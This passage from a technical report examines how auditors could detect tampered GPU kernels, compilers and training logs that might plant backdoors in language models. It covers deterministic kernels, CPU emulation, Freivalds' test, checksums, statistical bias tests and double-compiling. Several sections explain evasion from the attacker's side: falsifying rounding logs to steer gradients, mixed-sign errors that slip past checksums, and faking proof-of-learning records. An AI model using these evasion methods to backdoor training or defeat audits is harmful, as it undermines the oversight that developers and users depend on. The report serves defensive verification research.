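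The correction rule has a more serious problem. Srivastava and colleagues say that the auditor follows the log only near the halfway point, but the rule they define doesn't check for this. If the auditor's result rounded up and the log records "down", the auditor takes the next number below, however far the result was from halfway. An honest trainer's log would trigger this correction only in near-ties, but a dishonest trainer could write "down" or "up" anywhere and so choose the rounding direction of every layer output and gradient in the log.

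QuRA planted a backdoor during compression by making the same kind of choice, though with much larger rounding steps. A false log could push each number by half an FP32 step on average. By the earlier estimate for a billion numbers, a push of that size would take hundreds of thousands of training steps to exceed the gradient's noise. But this trainer would know the model and the data, so it could work out which directions to push in far better than a kernel could.

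The auditor can close this gap with little extra work by following the log only when its own FP64 result is no further from the halfway point than the known difference between GPUs. It can also count the corrections. Srivastava and colleagues mention an unusually large number of them as a sign of an attack, and steering whole layers through the log would take thousands or millions of corrections per step instead of about 25.

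### Fixing the order of addition

No log is necessary if both sides use kernels that add numbers in the same fixed order. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, wrote such kernels in 2025 for running finished language models, so that results no longer changed with batch size. According to Yang and colleagues, the new matrix kernels were about 20% slower than cuBLAS.

DeepSeek went further and fixed the order throughout training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says the company wanted identical bits in training and in use, and an easier way to trace sudden jumps in the loss. cuBLAS could not provide this, so DeepSeek replaced it with DeepGEMM, which mostly avoids split-K, a method that cuts long sums into pieces. Libraries often use split-K for small batches to keep more of the chip's processors busy. DeepSeek reports that the new kernels match or beat the usual split-K method in most major cases and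 that the total overhead is minimal, though it gives no percentage for the total.

Its attention kernels divide the work differently but add the numbers in the same order, so their results match bit for bit. One kernel processes a whole sequence of text on a single processor of the chip. Another spreads the sequence over several processors to finish the last few sequences faster.

DeepSeek's kernels are batch-invariant, meaning that an input produces the same bits whatever else is in its batch. An auditor can therefore check the forward pass of a single example. To recompute the weight gradient exactly, however, the auditor needs every example that the GPU processed in that step, because dW = XᵀG adds up contributions from all of them.

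*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a library called RepOps, which gives the same bits even on different GPU models. It runs all the operations that Llama language models need, always in the same order. Large matrix multiplications took less than 30% longer than in PyTorch with NVIDIA's library, but training a Llama model with about 1 billion weights took around 60% longer on an A100.

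The Verde protocol uses RepOps to settle disputes. A client asks two or more companies to train the same model, and if their final hashes differ, a referee finds out who is wrong without repeating the training:

1. Both companies send hashes of their checkpoints, and the referee finds the first interval in which they disagree.
2. They rerun that interval, saving checkpoints more often, until the dispute narrows to a single training step.
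3. They send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step, including the backward pass.
4. The referee recomputes the first operation on which they disagree.

With 100 checkpoints at each level, three rounds are enough to find one step among a million, and each company repeats only about 1% of the training. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources that the model requires. But the client has to pay for the training at least twice.

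If one company's matrix library were altered and the other's were not, the last step would identify the multiplication that went wrong. The referee would save the inputs to that multiplication, so an engineer could investigate a single matrix product instead of a whole training run.

### Predicting a GPU's results on an ordinary processor

An auditor could also imitate the kernels' arithmetic in software, without changing the laboratory's kernels. This first requires an exact model of the tensor cores. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) derived one by feeding the chips small matrices designed to reveal one property at a time. To find the order of addition, for example, they gave a subset of the products large values that cancelled and checked whether this changed the rest of the sum. They found that an A100-generation chip adds 16 products in two groups of eight, while the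 H100 adds all 16 at once.

Their models matched the GPUs on all of 100,000 random products of 16 × 16 matrices. Such models are also useful for checking other claims. Badash and colleagues give the example

65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001

and report that an L40S returned 0 and an A100 returned 0.0020. But according to their own model, an A100 drops anything smaller than about 0.00195 in a sum with numbers this large, so it should return 0 too. The H100 keeps one more bit and should return about 0.00195. The example probably names the wrong chip.

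Cankaya extended this approach from single multiplications to language models. Cankaya's emulator runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the tensor cores, the order of addition above them, and every conversion to BF16. For the GPU's fast exponential unit, Cankaya recorded the output for every possible 32-bit input in a 4-gigabyte table.

The emulator first did the matrix multiplications in the order used by CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open library of matrix kernels. Its predictions matched CUTLASS exactly on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. In one attention block of a model with 4 billion weights, it got all 71 million intermediate values right. It also matched a forward pass through all 36 layers on the A100.

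Matching cuBLAS was harder, because the auditor has to know which kernel the library used. On an L40 with a text of 256 tokens, cuBLAS used a different order of operations from CUTLASS in one multiplication, and 71% of the outputs differed, typically by one or two rounding steps. Cankaya found no obvious pattern in how cuBLAS selects kernels, so he built a catalogue by querying the library for the kernel it would use for each matrix size. With that catalogue, the emulator matched cuBLAS in every test except one multiplication on the H100 with a text of 100 tokens. There, cuBLAS had used a kernel from an undisclosed family called nvjet, and 37.9% of the emulator's values were wrong.

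Emulation is slow. Badash and colleagues needed 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro processor, or about 3 billion operations per second. A training step on 524,288 tokens for a model with 1 billion weights takes roughly 3 × 10¹⁵ operations, or about 12 days at that speed. But Badash and colleagues have not optimised the code, and an auditor could check a few multiplications instead of a whole step. Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of server processors could check a useful sample of a large AI service's output. That estimate assumes emulation is only about ten times slower than a processor's normal arithmetic, but the Hawkeye code is probably much slower than that.

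### Rebuilding cuBLAS

Yang and colleagues worked out cuBLAS's arithmetic by testing its outputs, then reproduced it in Triton. To find where cuBLAS splits a long sum, they filled a row with zeros except for 1,024, −1,024 and a tiny number. If the tiny number is added to 1,024 in the same partial sum, it is lost to rounding, and the result is 0 once the two large numbers cancel. If the large numbers cancel in a separate partial sum, the result is the tiny number. By moving the pair along a row of 576 entries, they found that cuBLAS had divided the row into three parts of 192.

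They repeated this for every kind of output from cuBLAS's selection rule and collected the results in a table. Their Triton version matched cuBLAS bit for bit on three generations of GPU, except at the sizes where cuBLAS omitted the end of the sum. On large multiplications, the Triton version ran at 56% to 93% of cuBLAS's speed. When they fused the multiplication with the next operation, it ran at 95% to 168% of the speed of cuBLAS followed by a separate kernel.

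They confirmed the fault in cuBLAS with a simple test that didn't use their Triton version. If both matrices contain only ones, every output must equal the number of products in the sum. With 8,648 products, cuBLAS returned 8,640. The kernel processes 64 products at a time, which makes 135 full blocks with eight left over. cuBLAS had divided the full blocks evenly among nine groups of threads, 15 each, and no group processed the last eight products.

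PyTorch's ordinary matrix multiplication never calls this routine, so the fault is unlikely to have affected much training. But such a fault can affect different sizes in different versions of a library. Of 12,282 sizes that Yang and colleagues tried on one GPU, a newer version of cuBLAS met the conditions for the fault on 193 and an older one on 309, with no overlap. Comparing the two versions could therefore have revealed both sets. The fault is in the nvjet family, which Cankaya's emulator could not predict. Since the Triton version matched cuBLAS on the H100 at every other size tested, it may be possible to extend the emulator to this family.

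Yang and colleagues also wrote programs that check whether two compiled kernels must give the same bits. For each output, the programs work out which numbers each kernel adds and in what order, then compare the results. In tests on 51,152 compiled versions of 47 kernels, they never wrongly classed two kernels as equivalent, but they do sometimes treat equivalent kernels as different. For flash attention, they sorted the versions into 2,655 groups, although the outputs fell into only 266.

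An auditor could use such a checker to confirm that a kernel compiled for another machine still adds numbers in the agreed order. But the NVIDIA checker reads PTX, so it can't detect a change made by the closed assembler, ptxas.

### What is missing for training

Most of this evidence comes from models that were already trained. Cankaya tested no backward passes, Badash and colleagues have not yet built their models of the tensor cores into a neural network, and Yang and colleagues did not measure how their kernels affect training. Srivastava and colleagues did recompute complete training runs, but the models were small and the method still has to be adapted to training spread over many machines.

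The backward pass is harder to reproduce than the forward pass because of atomic additions, whose order can vary between runs. Cankaya points out that some of the code in FlashAttention-3, a version of flash attention for the H100, uses them for gradients, as do some normalization kernels. FlashAttention-3 has an option that forces a fixed order. If a laboratory trained without such an option, an auditor could not recover the order of the additions from any record of the settings.

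Adding up gradients across GPUs can also give different results, because the sum depends on the order in which the network combines them. That order may change with the number of machines and the route the data takes. In DeepSeek's method, the GPUs first exchange their gradients and each GPU then adds up its share in FP32, so the order can be fixed. But for the sub-networks of its mixture-of-experts models, DeepSeek uses random rounding to convert the gradients to BF16 before sending them, so an auditor would need to reproduce the random choices.

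None of these obstacles looks fundamental. DeepSeek already trains very large models with deterministic kernels, which suggests that a laboratory could make its training steps repeatable if it planned for this from the start. An outside auditor would still need the data, the weights and a similar set of machines, and few laboratories would willingly provide them.

### A reference that does not share the fault

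An auditor who repeats a training step with the same altered cuBLAS gets the same wrong gradient and a matching hash. Similarly, by spreading across a site, fast16 could make a second machine produce the same wrong answer as the first. Verde has this weakness too, because its referee steps in only when two companies disagree. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that the referee will accept a wrong result if every company is dishonest. It would also accept one if the companies were honest but all used the same altered library.

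Imitating the library avoids running the altered code, but it can copy the alteration. For example, Cankaya's table of exponentials covers every possible input, so it can't miss a rare trigger, but if the GPU's software had returned a wrong value for some input, the table would contain that value too. Yang and colleagues could also have treated the missing end of the sum as a feature of cuBLAS and reproduced it. They recognised it as a fault because they knew from mathematics what the answer should be.

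A tensor core takes many numbers at once, so a table can't list its output for every possible input. Khattak and Mikaitis calculate that a single sum of 16 products has about 10⁷⁷ possible combinations of FP8 inputs. They compared their models with the chips on 10 million random inputs per setting, and on 100 million in one extended test. Even the larger test would almost certainly miss a trigger that occurred once in a trillion inputs.

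This concern has arisen in practice. Khattak and Mikaitis's own model missed a rare case, which they learned about from a user who had tried their software. Tensor cores normally line up all the products with the largest one, but when every product is extremely small, an A100 lines them up with a fixed value of 2⁻¹³² instead. Even on random inputs chosen to be very small, older models without this rule were wrong only 0.002% to 0.006% of the time.

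A model that misses a trigger can still be useful to an auditor. When the trigger fires in a real training step, the auditor will see that the altered kernel's output differs from the model's. Khattak and Mikaitis treat each mismatch as something missing from their model and revise the model until it matches the chip. That is a sensible way to describe hardware, but an auditor who did the same would add the attacker's change to the reference.

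The reference therefore needs its own written specification, agreed before training, that gives the order of addition, the number of bits at each stage and the rounding. When the laboratory's result differs from the reference, the specification shows which is wrong. "Multiply these matrices" isn't precise enough, because many slightly different answers would satisfy it. Yang and colleagues' descriptions of cuBLAS's kernels have roughly the right form, since they record everything that affects the bits and leave out settings that affect only speed. *Vosti* (2026) is an effort to specify and verify deterministic language models, but it covers finished models, not training.

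For the tensor cores, the specification has to rely on measurements, but engineers can make these without using cuBLAS. Badash and colleagues wrote small programs that call the multiplication instruction directly, and Khattak and Mikaitis inspected the compiled files to confirm that they contained the expected instruction. An altered matrix library could not affect these measurements, but an altered assembler or driver might.

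One of Cankaya's results is probably the best existing independent check on cuBLAS. At 4,000 tokens, the emulator used CUTLASS's order of addition, without the cuBLAS catalogue, to predict the output of four matrix multiplications in an attention block. cuBLAS returned exactly the same bits. If cuBLAS had been altered in a way that affected its output on those inputs, the bits would have differed. The test covered only a few multiplications in the forward pass of one model, but the same approach could work for dW and dX.

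How much a match proves depends on what the auditor uses for the recomputation:

| Recomputation with | Can reveal | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same library on another machine | A faulty chip, or tampering with one machine | Any change to the library |
| A fresh copy of the same version from the vendor | Tampering after release | A change made by the vendor |
| A model fitted to the library's output | A trigger that never fired during fitting | Faults copied during fitting |
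| An open library with a known order of addition | A change to the closed library | A change to a shared assembler or driver |
| A program for ordinary processors, written from a specification | A change anywhere in the GPU software | Mistakes in the specification |

Even the last of these can reveal a triggered alteration only if the auditor recomputes a step in which the trigger fired. The original run must also have added numbers in the specified order. A laboratory that trains with cuBLAS can't check its steps bit for bit against RepOps, because the two libraries add in different orders and would normally disagree even if both worked correctly. The laboratory would have to use a library with a specified order from the start, or rely on a description of cuBLAS that outsiders have worked out for that exact version.

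## What can be checked when the bits do not match?

Many training runs don't meet the conditions for an exact comparison. The laboratory may have used kernels with atomic additions, or the auditor may have a different type of GPU. The auditor then has to decide how large a difference to accept, and an attacker can alter a kernel so that its errors stay within that limit.

### Thresholds measured across GPUs

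*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for checking the output of finished models that someone else runs. It sets separate limits for every operation in a model and uses two kinds, one from theory and one from measurement.

The theoretical limit bounds rounding error, like the earlier formula for long sums. Yao and colleagues also calculate a tighter version, which assumes that roundings are independent and holds with at least 99.93% probability. For a sum of 4,096 products, it lowers the multiplier in the formula from 4,095 to about 256.

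To set the measured limits, they ran 50 inputs through each model on four types of NVIDIA GPU (RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100). They compared each operation's outputs between every pair of GPUs and recorded the distribution of the differences, for example the size that 90% of them stayed below. They kept the largest results and multiplied them by three as a safety margin. For the language models BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, the measured limits were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the worst-case bounds. For ResNet-152, an image classifier, the gap was much smaller.

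TAO settles a disagreement in four stages:

1. The provider runs the model and publishes hashes of the model, the input and the output.
2. A challenger repeats the run and objects if the difference exceeds the measured thresholds.
3. The provider divides the model's operations into consecutive groups, and the challenger picks the first group whose output differs too much. They divide that group again, and continue until one operation is left.
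4. The provider loses if the result of that operation breaks the theoretical bound. If it doesn't, a committee recomputes the operation and votes, using the measured thresholds.

Verde also narrows a dispute to one operation, but it requires identical bits. TAO took 11 to 13 rounds to narrow a dispute in models with 1,000 to 5,000 operations, halving the set of operations each round. The challenger did 0.4 to 1.2 times as much computation as an ordinary run. These tests included a fourth model, the image generator Stable Diffusion.

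Yao and colleagues then attacked their own method by trying to change the model's prediction to a chosen alternative. They added small errors to the results of many operations, using gradients to choose the errors and keeping each one within the limit. They sorted the alternatives into five groups by how close each already was to being the model's prediction. The table shows the highest success rate among the groups.

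| Model | Measured thresholds | Bounds that assume independent roundings | Full worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0% | 0% | 58.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 2.4% | 12.6% |

The paper's headline figure for attacks under theoretical bounds is 2.4%, but the full worst-case bounds gave attackers much more room to tamper. The measured thresholds still stopped every attack when loosened threefold, and they raised no false alarms on 1,000 honest inputs per model.

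This is strong evidence about a single run of a finished model, where the errors have to change the answer at once. In training, small errors can build up over many steps. Suppose an attacker could shift each of a billion numbers in a gradient by a hundred-thousandth of its normal noise, in a useful pattern. The combined shift would be 0.32 times the noise in one step, by the earlier formula δ√D. If the shift stayed the same at every step, its total would exceed the accumulated noise after about ten steps.

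TAO's thresholds would not be designed to detect this, because they limit the size of each error and ignore its sign. All four types of GPU also came from NVIDIA, so they could share an altered library. Yao and colleagues suggest extending TAO to training by first finding the earliest disputed step, but they tested it only on finished models, in FP32.

### Freivalds' test

An auditor can check a matrix product without repeating the multiplication or knowing which kernel the library used. To check whether C = AB, Freivalds' test picks a random vector r and compares

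Cr with A(Br)

If C is the correct product of A and B, A(Br) and Cr are equal in exact arithmetic. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a faulty kernel returns 51 in place of 50. With r = (1, 1), Br is (11, 15) and A(Br) is (41, 93). The faulty C gives Cr = (41, 94), so the test detects the error.

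With r = (1, 0), the test would have missed the error, because that vector ignores the second column. If each entry of r is 0 or 1 at random, a wrong product passes at most half the time, so testing with ten such vectors reduces the chance of a miss to less than one in a thousand. Choosing the entries from more values makes a miss less likely. *Maverick* (2026) puts the chance at no more than one divided by the number of possible values, for exact arithmetic in a finite number system.

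The auditor has to choose r after the kernel has returned C. If the kernel had access to r = (1, 1) beforehand, it could raise one entry in a row of C, lower its neighbour by the same amount, and pass the check.

Multiplying two square matrices of side n the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. Freivalds' test checks the result with three matrix-vector products, which take 3n². For n = 4,096, that is about 1,400 times fewer multiplications. The saving is smaller in practice, because a GPU multiplies a matrix by a single vector inefficiently. *Kernel Contracts* reports how long it took to test FP32 products of this size with ten vectors on an H100. Using the vectors one at a time took 55% as long as the original multiplication, and using them together took 8%. Based on operation counts alone, the test would take 0.7% as long. For matrices of side 32,768, the measured time fell to about 0.5%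 of the original multiplication time in FP32 and 2.7% in BF16.

The test also works on the backward pass. To check dW = XᵀG, the auditor compares dW·r with Xᵀ(Gr). The auditor should do these small calculations with software that doesn't depend on the suspect library. An ordinary processor would be fast enough for a sample.

Floating-point rounding makes Cr and A(Br) differ slightly even when the kernel is correct, so the auditor again needs a tolerance, which limits the faults the test can find. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) explains that the chance of missing a fault then depends on the fault's size and the precision of the arithmetic. In the *Kernel Contracts* measurements, the test never detected a single-entry change of half the tolerance or less, and always detected one of 1.5 times the tolerance or more.

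### Checksums from fault-tolerant computing

Engineers have long used a similar test to catch hardware faults. They replace the random vector with a vector of ones, so that Cr contains the sum of each row of C. A second checksum, which weights the entries in each row by 1, 2, 3 and so on, can locate a fault. In the example, the second row's ordinary sum is too high by 1 and its weighted sum is too high by 2. Dividing 2 by 1 shows that the error is in column 2, and subtracting 1 from that entry corrects it.

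Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured how well ordinary checksums work for BF16 on an NVIDIA T4. Because the classical formula for the tolerance fails at this precision for sums of 4,096 products, Khosla measured the differences in about 80 million rows from fault-free multiplications and estimated a threshold that would cause one false alarm in a million multiplications. Khosla then flipped bits in the results. The checksum caught 76% of single flips in the exponent, below the 90% target set before the experiment. It caught none of 600 results with flips in the three lowest bits, even when four bits had changed.

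The missed changes were too small to reach the alarm threshold. A typical entry in Khosla's matrices was about 21, and rounding it to BF16 causes an error of about 0.035. Over a row of 4,096 entries, these errors typically add up to about 2.3. The threshold is about 13, so a single entry has to be wrong by more than half its typical size to trigger an alarm. Flipping the lowest bits changes an entry by at most about 3%.

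Better thresholds help somewhat. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) lowers the threshold to between 7 and 20 times the actual rounding error in FP32, but in BF16 it is still 48 to 158 times the error. Gao, Hua and Chen calculate that checking the FP32 totals before the kernel rounds them to BF16 would detect errors about 1,000 times smaller. This requires changing the kernel, which outsiders can't do in cuBLAS, and a tampered kernel could report a false checksum. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) describes a check that runs after an unmodified kernel has finished, reaches the precision of the kernel's running total and can locate several wrong entries.

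Checksums have also done badly on real faults. Ma and colleagues tried one on the 15 faulty machines in their study and found it unreliable. According to Khosla, it missed the faults on 14 of them, even in FP32, and raised false alarms on healthy machines in BF16. Ma and colleagues recommend having an extra machine repeat another machine's work in each step and compare the gradients. To catch an altered library, the extra machine would have to use different software, which would again cause ordinary rounding differences.

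Checksums are much more sensitive to errors that have the same sign in every entry. In Khosla's setup, a row would cross the threshold if its entries were too high by an average of only 0.0032, less than a tenth of the typical rounding error. But a kernel could avoid this by raising half the entries and lowering the others. Using a secret vector of random signs prevents the kernel from cancelling the errors this way, but small shifts then accumulate no faster than rounding errors do. If every entry were shifted by one hundredth of its rounding error, the shift in the total would still be about one hundredth of the total's rounding error.

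### Averaging errors with their signs

An auditor who suspects a bias can measure it directly. The auditor recomputes some entries in a more precise format, such as FP64, subtracts these reference values from the kernel's results, and averages the differences without removing their signs. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of s, the average of n errors has a standard error of

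s / √n

Suppose the kernel also adds a constant shift of b·s. The shift is three standard errors above zero when b√n = 3, or n = (3/b)².

| Constant shift, as a share of the noise | Values needed to see it at three standard errors |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 900 |
| One hundredth | 90,000 |
| One thousandth | 9 million |
| One ten-thousandth | 900 million |

This takes little compute because the auditor can recompute single entries instead of whole matrices. For a product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, recomputing 90,000 entries takes about 0.5% of the original multiplications.

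A nonzero average doesn't prove tampering, because some chips have biased errors by design, so the auditor needs to know how much bias the hardware should cause. The errors may also be correlated, for instance when many entries share the same inputs, which makes the true uncertainty larger than s/√n. Sampling from many steps reduces this problem.

Errors of mixed sign are harder to find. If a kernel raises half the entries by a hundredth of the noise and lowers the other half by the same amount, the errors average to zero however many values the auditor collects. Grouping the entries before averaging can reveal simple patterns. For example, averaging the errors separately for positive and negative entries would expose a kernel that pulls every number towards zero.

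An attacker with a chosen direction could use a pattern with no such simple rule. If the pattern stays the same, an auditor could look for it by multiplying the errors at the same position in two different steps. If the errors are independent, the products average to zero, but a fixed shift adds a positive amount whether the shift is up or down. For a shift of one hundredth of the noise, that amount is only one ten-thousandth of the noise in each product, so the test needs about 900 million products, or 54 pairs of complete matrices. The test would fail if the pattern changed from step to step, and a backdoor attack might well need such changes because the useful direction moves as the model learns.

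### How many calls to sample

Some alterations act only occasionally. The earlier formula for missed triggers also shows how many calls an auditor should check. If a fraction p of a kernel's results are wrong, the chance that k random checks include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If one call in a thousand is wrong, a random sample of 3,200 calls has a 96% chance of including at least one wrong call. If one in a million is wrong, a 95% chance requires about 3 million samples. In general, if a small fraction p of calls is wrong, a 95% chance requires about 3/p samples.

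The formula assumes that the test detects every wrong result in the sample. If it detects only 76% of them, as Khosla's checksum did for exponent flips, the auditor must replace p with 0.76p, and the chance of detection in the first example falls from 96% to 91%. Taking more samples doesn't help with errors that the test can't detect at all.

The auditor should therefore test each sampled call separately before combining the results. If one call per million had a shift of one hundredth of the noise, the shift would be undetectable in an overall average, but it would appear at three standard errors in a test of 90,000 entries from the affected call. Across 3 million untampered calls, chance alone would produce about 8,000 results that far from zero. Requiring six standard errors would remove nearly all of these false alarms, but the auditor would need to check 360,000 entries per call to detect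 the same shift.

The samples have to come from real training, since random matrices rarely activate a trigger. The choice of which calls to check also has to be unpredictable, because a tampered kernel that could detect a test call would behave correctly for that call. A sound procedure would let the kernel finish, keep its inputs and output, and only then decide at random whether to check them. Anyone who can alter the sampling software could defeat this, so it needs the same protection as the reference computation.

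### How attackers defeated proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed a way for developers to show that they had trained a model. The developer saves the weights at intervals and records the data used in each interval. A verifier reruns the training for some of these intervals and accepts each one if the new weights are close enough to the saved ones.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, showed that someone who had stolen a finished model could fake such a record with very little computation. The thief picks some starting weights, draws a straight line from them to the stolen weights, and presents points along the line as the saved weights. The thief also claims to have trained with a learning rate close to zero, so the weights hardly move when the verifier repeats an interval. The recorded change over that interval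 is also tiny, so the difference between the repeated and recorded results falls within the tolerance.

For example, suppose one weight has to move by 1 and the verifier accepts differences of up to 0.01. The thief records 1,000 intervals, each moving the weight by 0.001. When the verifier recomputes an interval, the weight barely moves, so the result differs from the record by about 0.001 and the interval passes. The verifier starts each check from the recorded weights, so it measures only the error within that interval and misses the total, which reaches about 1.

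Fang and colleagues tested this on two image classifiers, and the fake records passed even when the verifier checked every interval. A smaller fixed tolerance would not have helped, because the thief could record smaller steps and honest records would start to fail. Making the tolerance proportional to the size of each update stopped all the attacks known at the time. Fang and colleagues could not prove that this was the best rule, and they call finding the best one an open problem.

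The original scheme also saved time by checking only the largest updates in each pass through the data. Fang and colleagues exploited this too. When the verifier checked the five largest, they did five genuine updates with a high learning rate and made up the rest, and the verifier picked the five genuine ones every time.

A thief who invents a record can alter far more than a kernel, which can only change the results of its own calculations. But the same weakness would let a steady bias in a kernel go undetected, because a verifier who judges each interval separately would accept it every time. Adding up the signed differences over many intervals should make both the invented record and the biased kernel easier to detect, since ordinary rounding differences would largely cancel.

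### The cost of cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof of training would remove the need for tolerances. The developer would publish a short file showing that the weights follow from the stated data and method, and an auditor could check the file without repeating the training. With a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor would learn nothing else about the weights or data. A proof that covered every multiplication would fail if an altered kernel had changed any of the results.

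The main obstacle is the time it takes to produce these proofs. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites Kaizen, a system that needs about 15 minutes for each training step of VGG-11, an older image classifier. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years. The paper also cites related proofs for privacy-preserving training, which can take about 100 hours even on a small image dataset. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a faster system, zkDL, which proves the forward and backward passes of a network with 10 million weights in tens of seconds.

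Fine-tuning takes less computation to prove when it trains only small added matrices, called adapters, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving time per step, depending on the size of the adapters. At that rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take about two to four days. Checking the proof of one step took less than a hundredth of a second on a laptop.

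Most proof systems also replace floating-point numbers with integers, as Yao and colleagues point out. A proof about integer arithmetic doesn't cover the rounding in an ordinary BF16 run, so a developer would have to train the model in the arithmetic that the proof describes. In exact integer arithmetic, Freivalds' test would have no rounding noise, so the auditor could use it to detect an error of any size in a matrix product, with far less computation than a cryptographic proof requires.

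Liang and colleagues reduce the computation needed by proving something narrower. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves what score the model gets on it. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof uses an integer copy of the weights and doesn't cover how the developer produced the original weights. A model trained with an altered kernel would pass if it scored well on the chosen text, and so would a model with a backdoor if the text didn't contain the trigger.

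## Can the software be read, rebuilt or proved correct?

Recomputation and statistical checks examine the results of particular calculations, so they miss alterations that did not affect those calculations. Engineers can also look for alterations in the software itself before training starts. They can check who released each file, rebuild it from source, replace closed parts with open ones, or prove that the code computes what it should.

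### What a signature shows

A digital signature is evidence of who released a file. The publisher signs the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A certificate ties that public key to the publisher's name.

Code signing depends on the key staying secret. In February 2022, a hacking group called Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA's network and later published stolen files, including two code-signing certificates with their keys. Other people soon used them to sign malware to make it appear to come from NVIDIA. Both certificates had expired years earlier, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them because of a rule meant to keep old drivers working.

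A genuine signature can be just as misleading. It narrows down who could have changed the file but is no evidence of what the file does. If an NVIDIA engineer altered cuBLAS, or an intruder altered it before the company signed it, the file would carry a valid signature from the current key. The malicious Ultralytics packages likewise had authentic publishing records.

Hashes are more useful when customers compare them with each other, because the comparison could reveal that a vendor had sent an altered cuBLAS to one laboratory. A public, permanent log of every release would make that comparison automatic. Neither method would expose an alteration that the vendor sent to everyone.

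### Rebuilding a file from its source

A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, tools and settings gets exactly the same file. Several organisations can then build a release separately and compare hashes, so users don't have to trust the machine that produced it. This would probably have exposed the code that the Ultralytics attacker added during the build.

Many builds are not reproducible by default because the tools record the time or a folder name in the finished file, or add components in whatever order the disk returns them. The developers of Debian, a version of Linux, have spent more than a decade removing such differences from its packages.

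Outsiders could rebuild PyTorch, Triton and the open parts of XLA and compare hashes, but they can't rebuild cuBLAS or ptxas without the source. Matching hashes also don't rule out tampering, because if everyone uses the same compiler and it contains a trick like Thompson's, every rebuild will contain the same hidden code.

### Diverse double-compiling

The computer scientist David A. Wheeler described a way around this in 2005 and developed it further in a 2009 doctoral thesis. Suppose an auditor suspects compiler A, which its makers built by compiling its source code with A itself. The auditor needs that source code and a second compiler, B, for the same language. B can be slow or old, and it may contain backdoors, as long as they don't affect this test.

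1. The auditor compiles A's source with B. The result, A₁, should behave as the source describes, although its machine code differs from A's because B generated it.
2. The auditor compiles A's source again, this time with A₁. The result is A₂.
3. The auditor compares A₂ with the original A, bit by bit.

If A contains no code that is missing from its source, A and A₁ behave identically even though their machine code differs. They therefore produce the same output from the same source, so A₂ matches A exactly. If A does contain hidden code, B would not normally add that code to A₁, so A₂ won't contain it and the comparison will fail. For the comparison to pass, B would have to recognise A's source and insert the same hidden code.

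The method works only if the compiler always gives the same output for the same input. If an older compiler built A, the auditor also needs the older compiler's source. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, a widely used compiler, with Intel's compiler as the second one. He also applied it to a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler, and the comparison exposed the corruption. A match shows that a compiler corresponds to its source, but someone still has to read the source to check whether it is harmless.

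### Applying it to Triton and XLA

Much of Triton and XLA is written in C++, and neither compiles itself, so the hidden code would have to come from the C++ compiler that built them. An auditor could check that compiler by double-compiling it, use it to build Triton from source, and compare the result with the released file. Triton's standard build downloads a prebuilt copy of LLVM, so the auditor would need to build LLVM from source too.

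A simpler test is to build Triton with two C++ compilers, GCC and Clang, and compare the PTX that the two copies generate. The copies will differ as files, but they should generate the same PTX for the same kernel. If one of the C++ compilers had inserted malicious code into Triton, the PTX would differ for any kernel that the code affected. The auditor could check every kernel in a training job this way without using a GPU. XLA would take more preparation because it chooses between kernels by timing them and can call cuBLAS and cuDNN, so the auditor would first have to make those choices the same for both copies.

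Neither test covers the step where ptxas compiles PTX into machine code. Double-compiling requires a compiler's source code, which NVIDIA doesn't publish for ptxas. The PTX compiler in the driver is a poor independent check because it comes from the same company. Comparing two versions of ptxas could reveal a recent change, but new versions also produce different machine code for legitimate reasons. To check this step, auditors would have to examine the machine code itself.

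### Reading the machine code

*PTXAS v13.0*, a set of reverse-engineering notes, describes ptxas as a 37.7-megabyte program that NVIDIA built in-house with no code from LLVM. Understanding all of it from the binary would be a huge job, but checking its output for the limited set of kernels in one training run is more realistic.

NVIDIA offers a disassembler, which prints machine code (which NVIDIA calls SASS) as readable text, but no public tool for turning that text back into machine code on recent data-centre chips. *Learning Exact NVIDIA SASS Encoders with F₂ Linear Algebra* (Gai, 2026) describes an open tool, F2Asm, that does this. F2Asm learns from pairs of text and machine code how each of an instruction's 128 bits depends on its registers and numbers, by solving a system of equations in which every value is 0 or 1. If the examples don't determine an instruction's bits, F2Asm does not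 encode it.

Gai tested F2Asm on 3,225 compiled files from NVIDIA's libraries and other software for Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips. F2Asm turned the disassembled text back into 3.4 billion bytes of executable code, and every byte matched the original.

The work also showed that NVIDIA's disassembler sometimes prints the same text for different instructions. On Rubin, for instance, it leaves out part of a synchronisation instruction, although one bit of the machine code records it. F2Asm recovers such details from the original bits. An inspector who read only the printed text could miss a change to them, though there is no evidence that NVIDIA hid them deliberately.

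Machine code is hard to interpret even when its complete text is available. *CuLifter* (2026) explains that machine code loses much of PTX's structure, including which registers hold whole numbers and which hold floating-point numbers. CuLifter reconstructs a typed form that analysis tools can handle. An auditor might one day use such a tool to compare machine code with the PTX that ptxas compiled it from.

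### Open replacements and their speed

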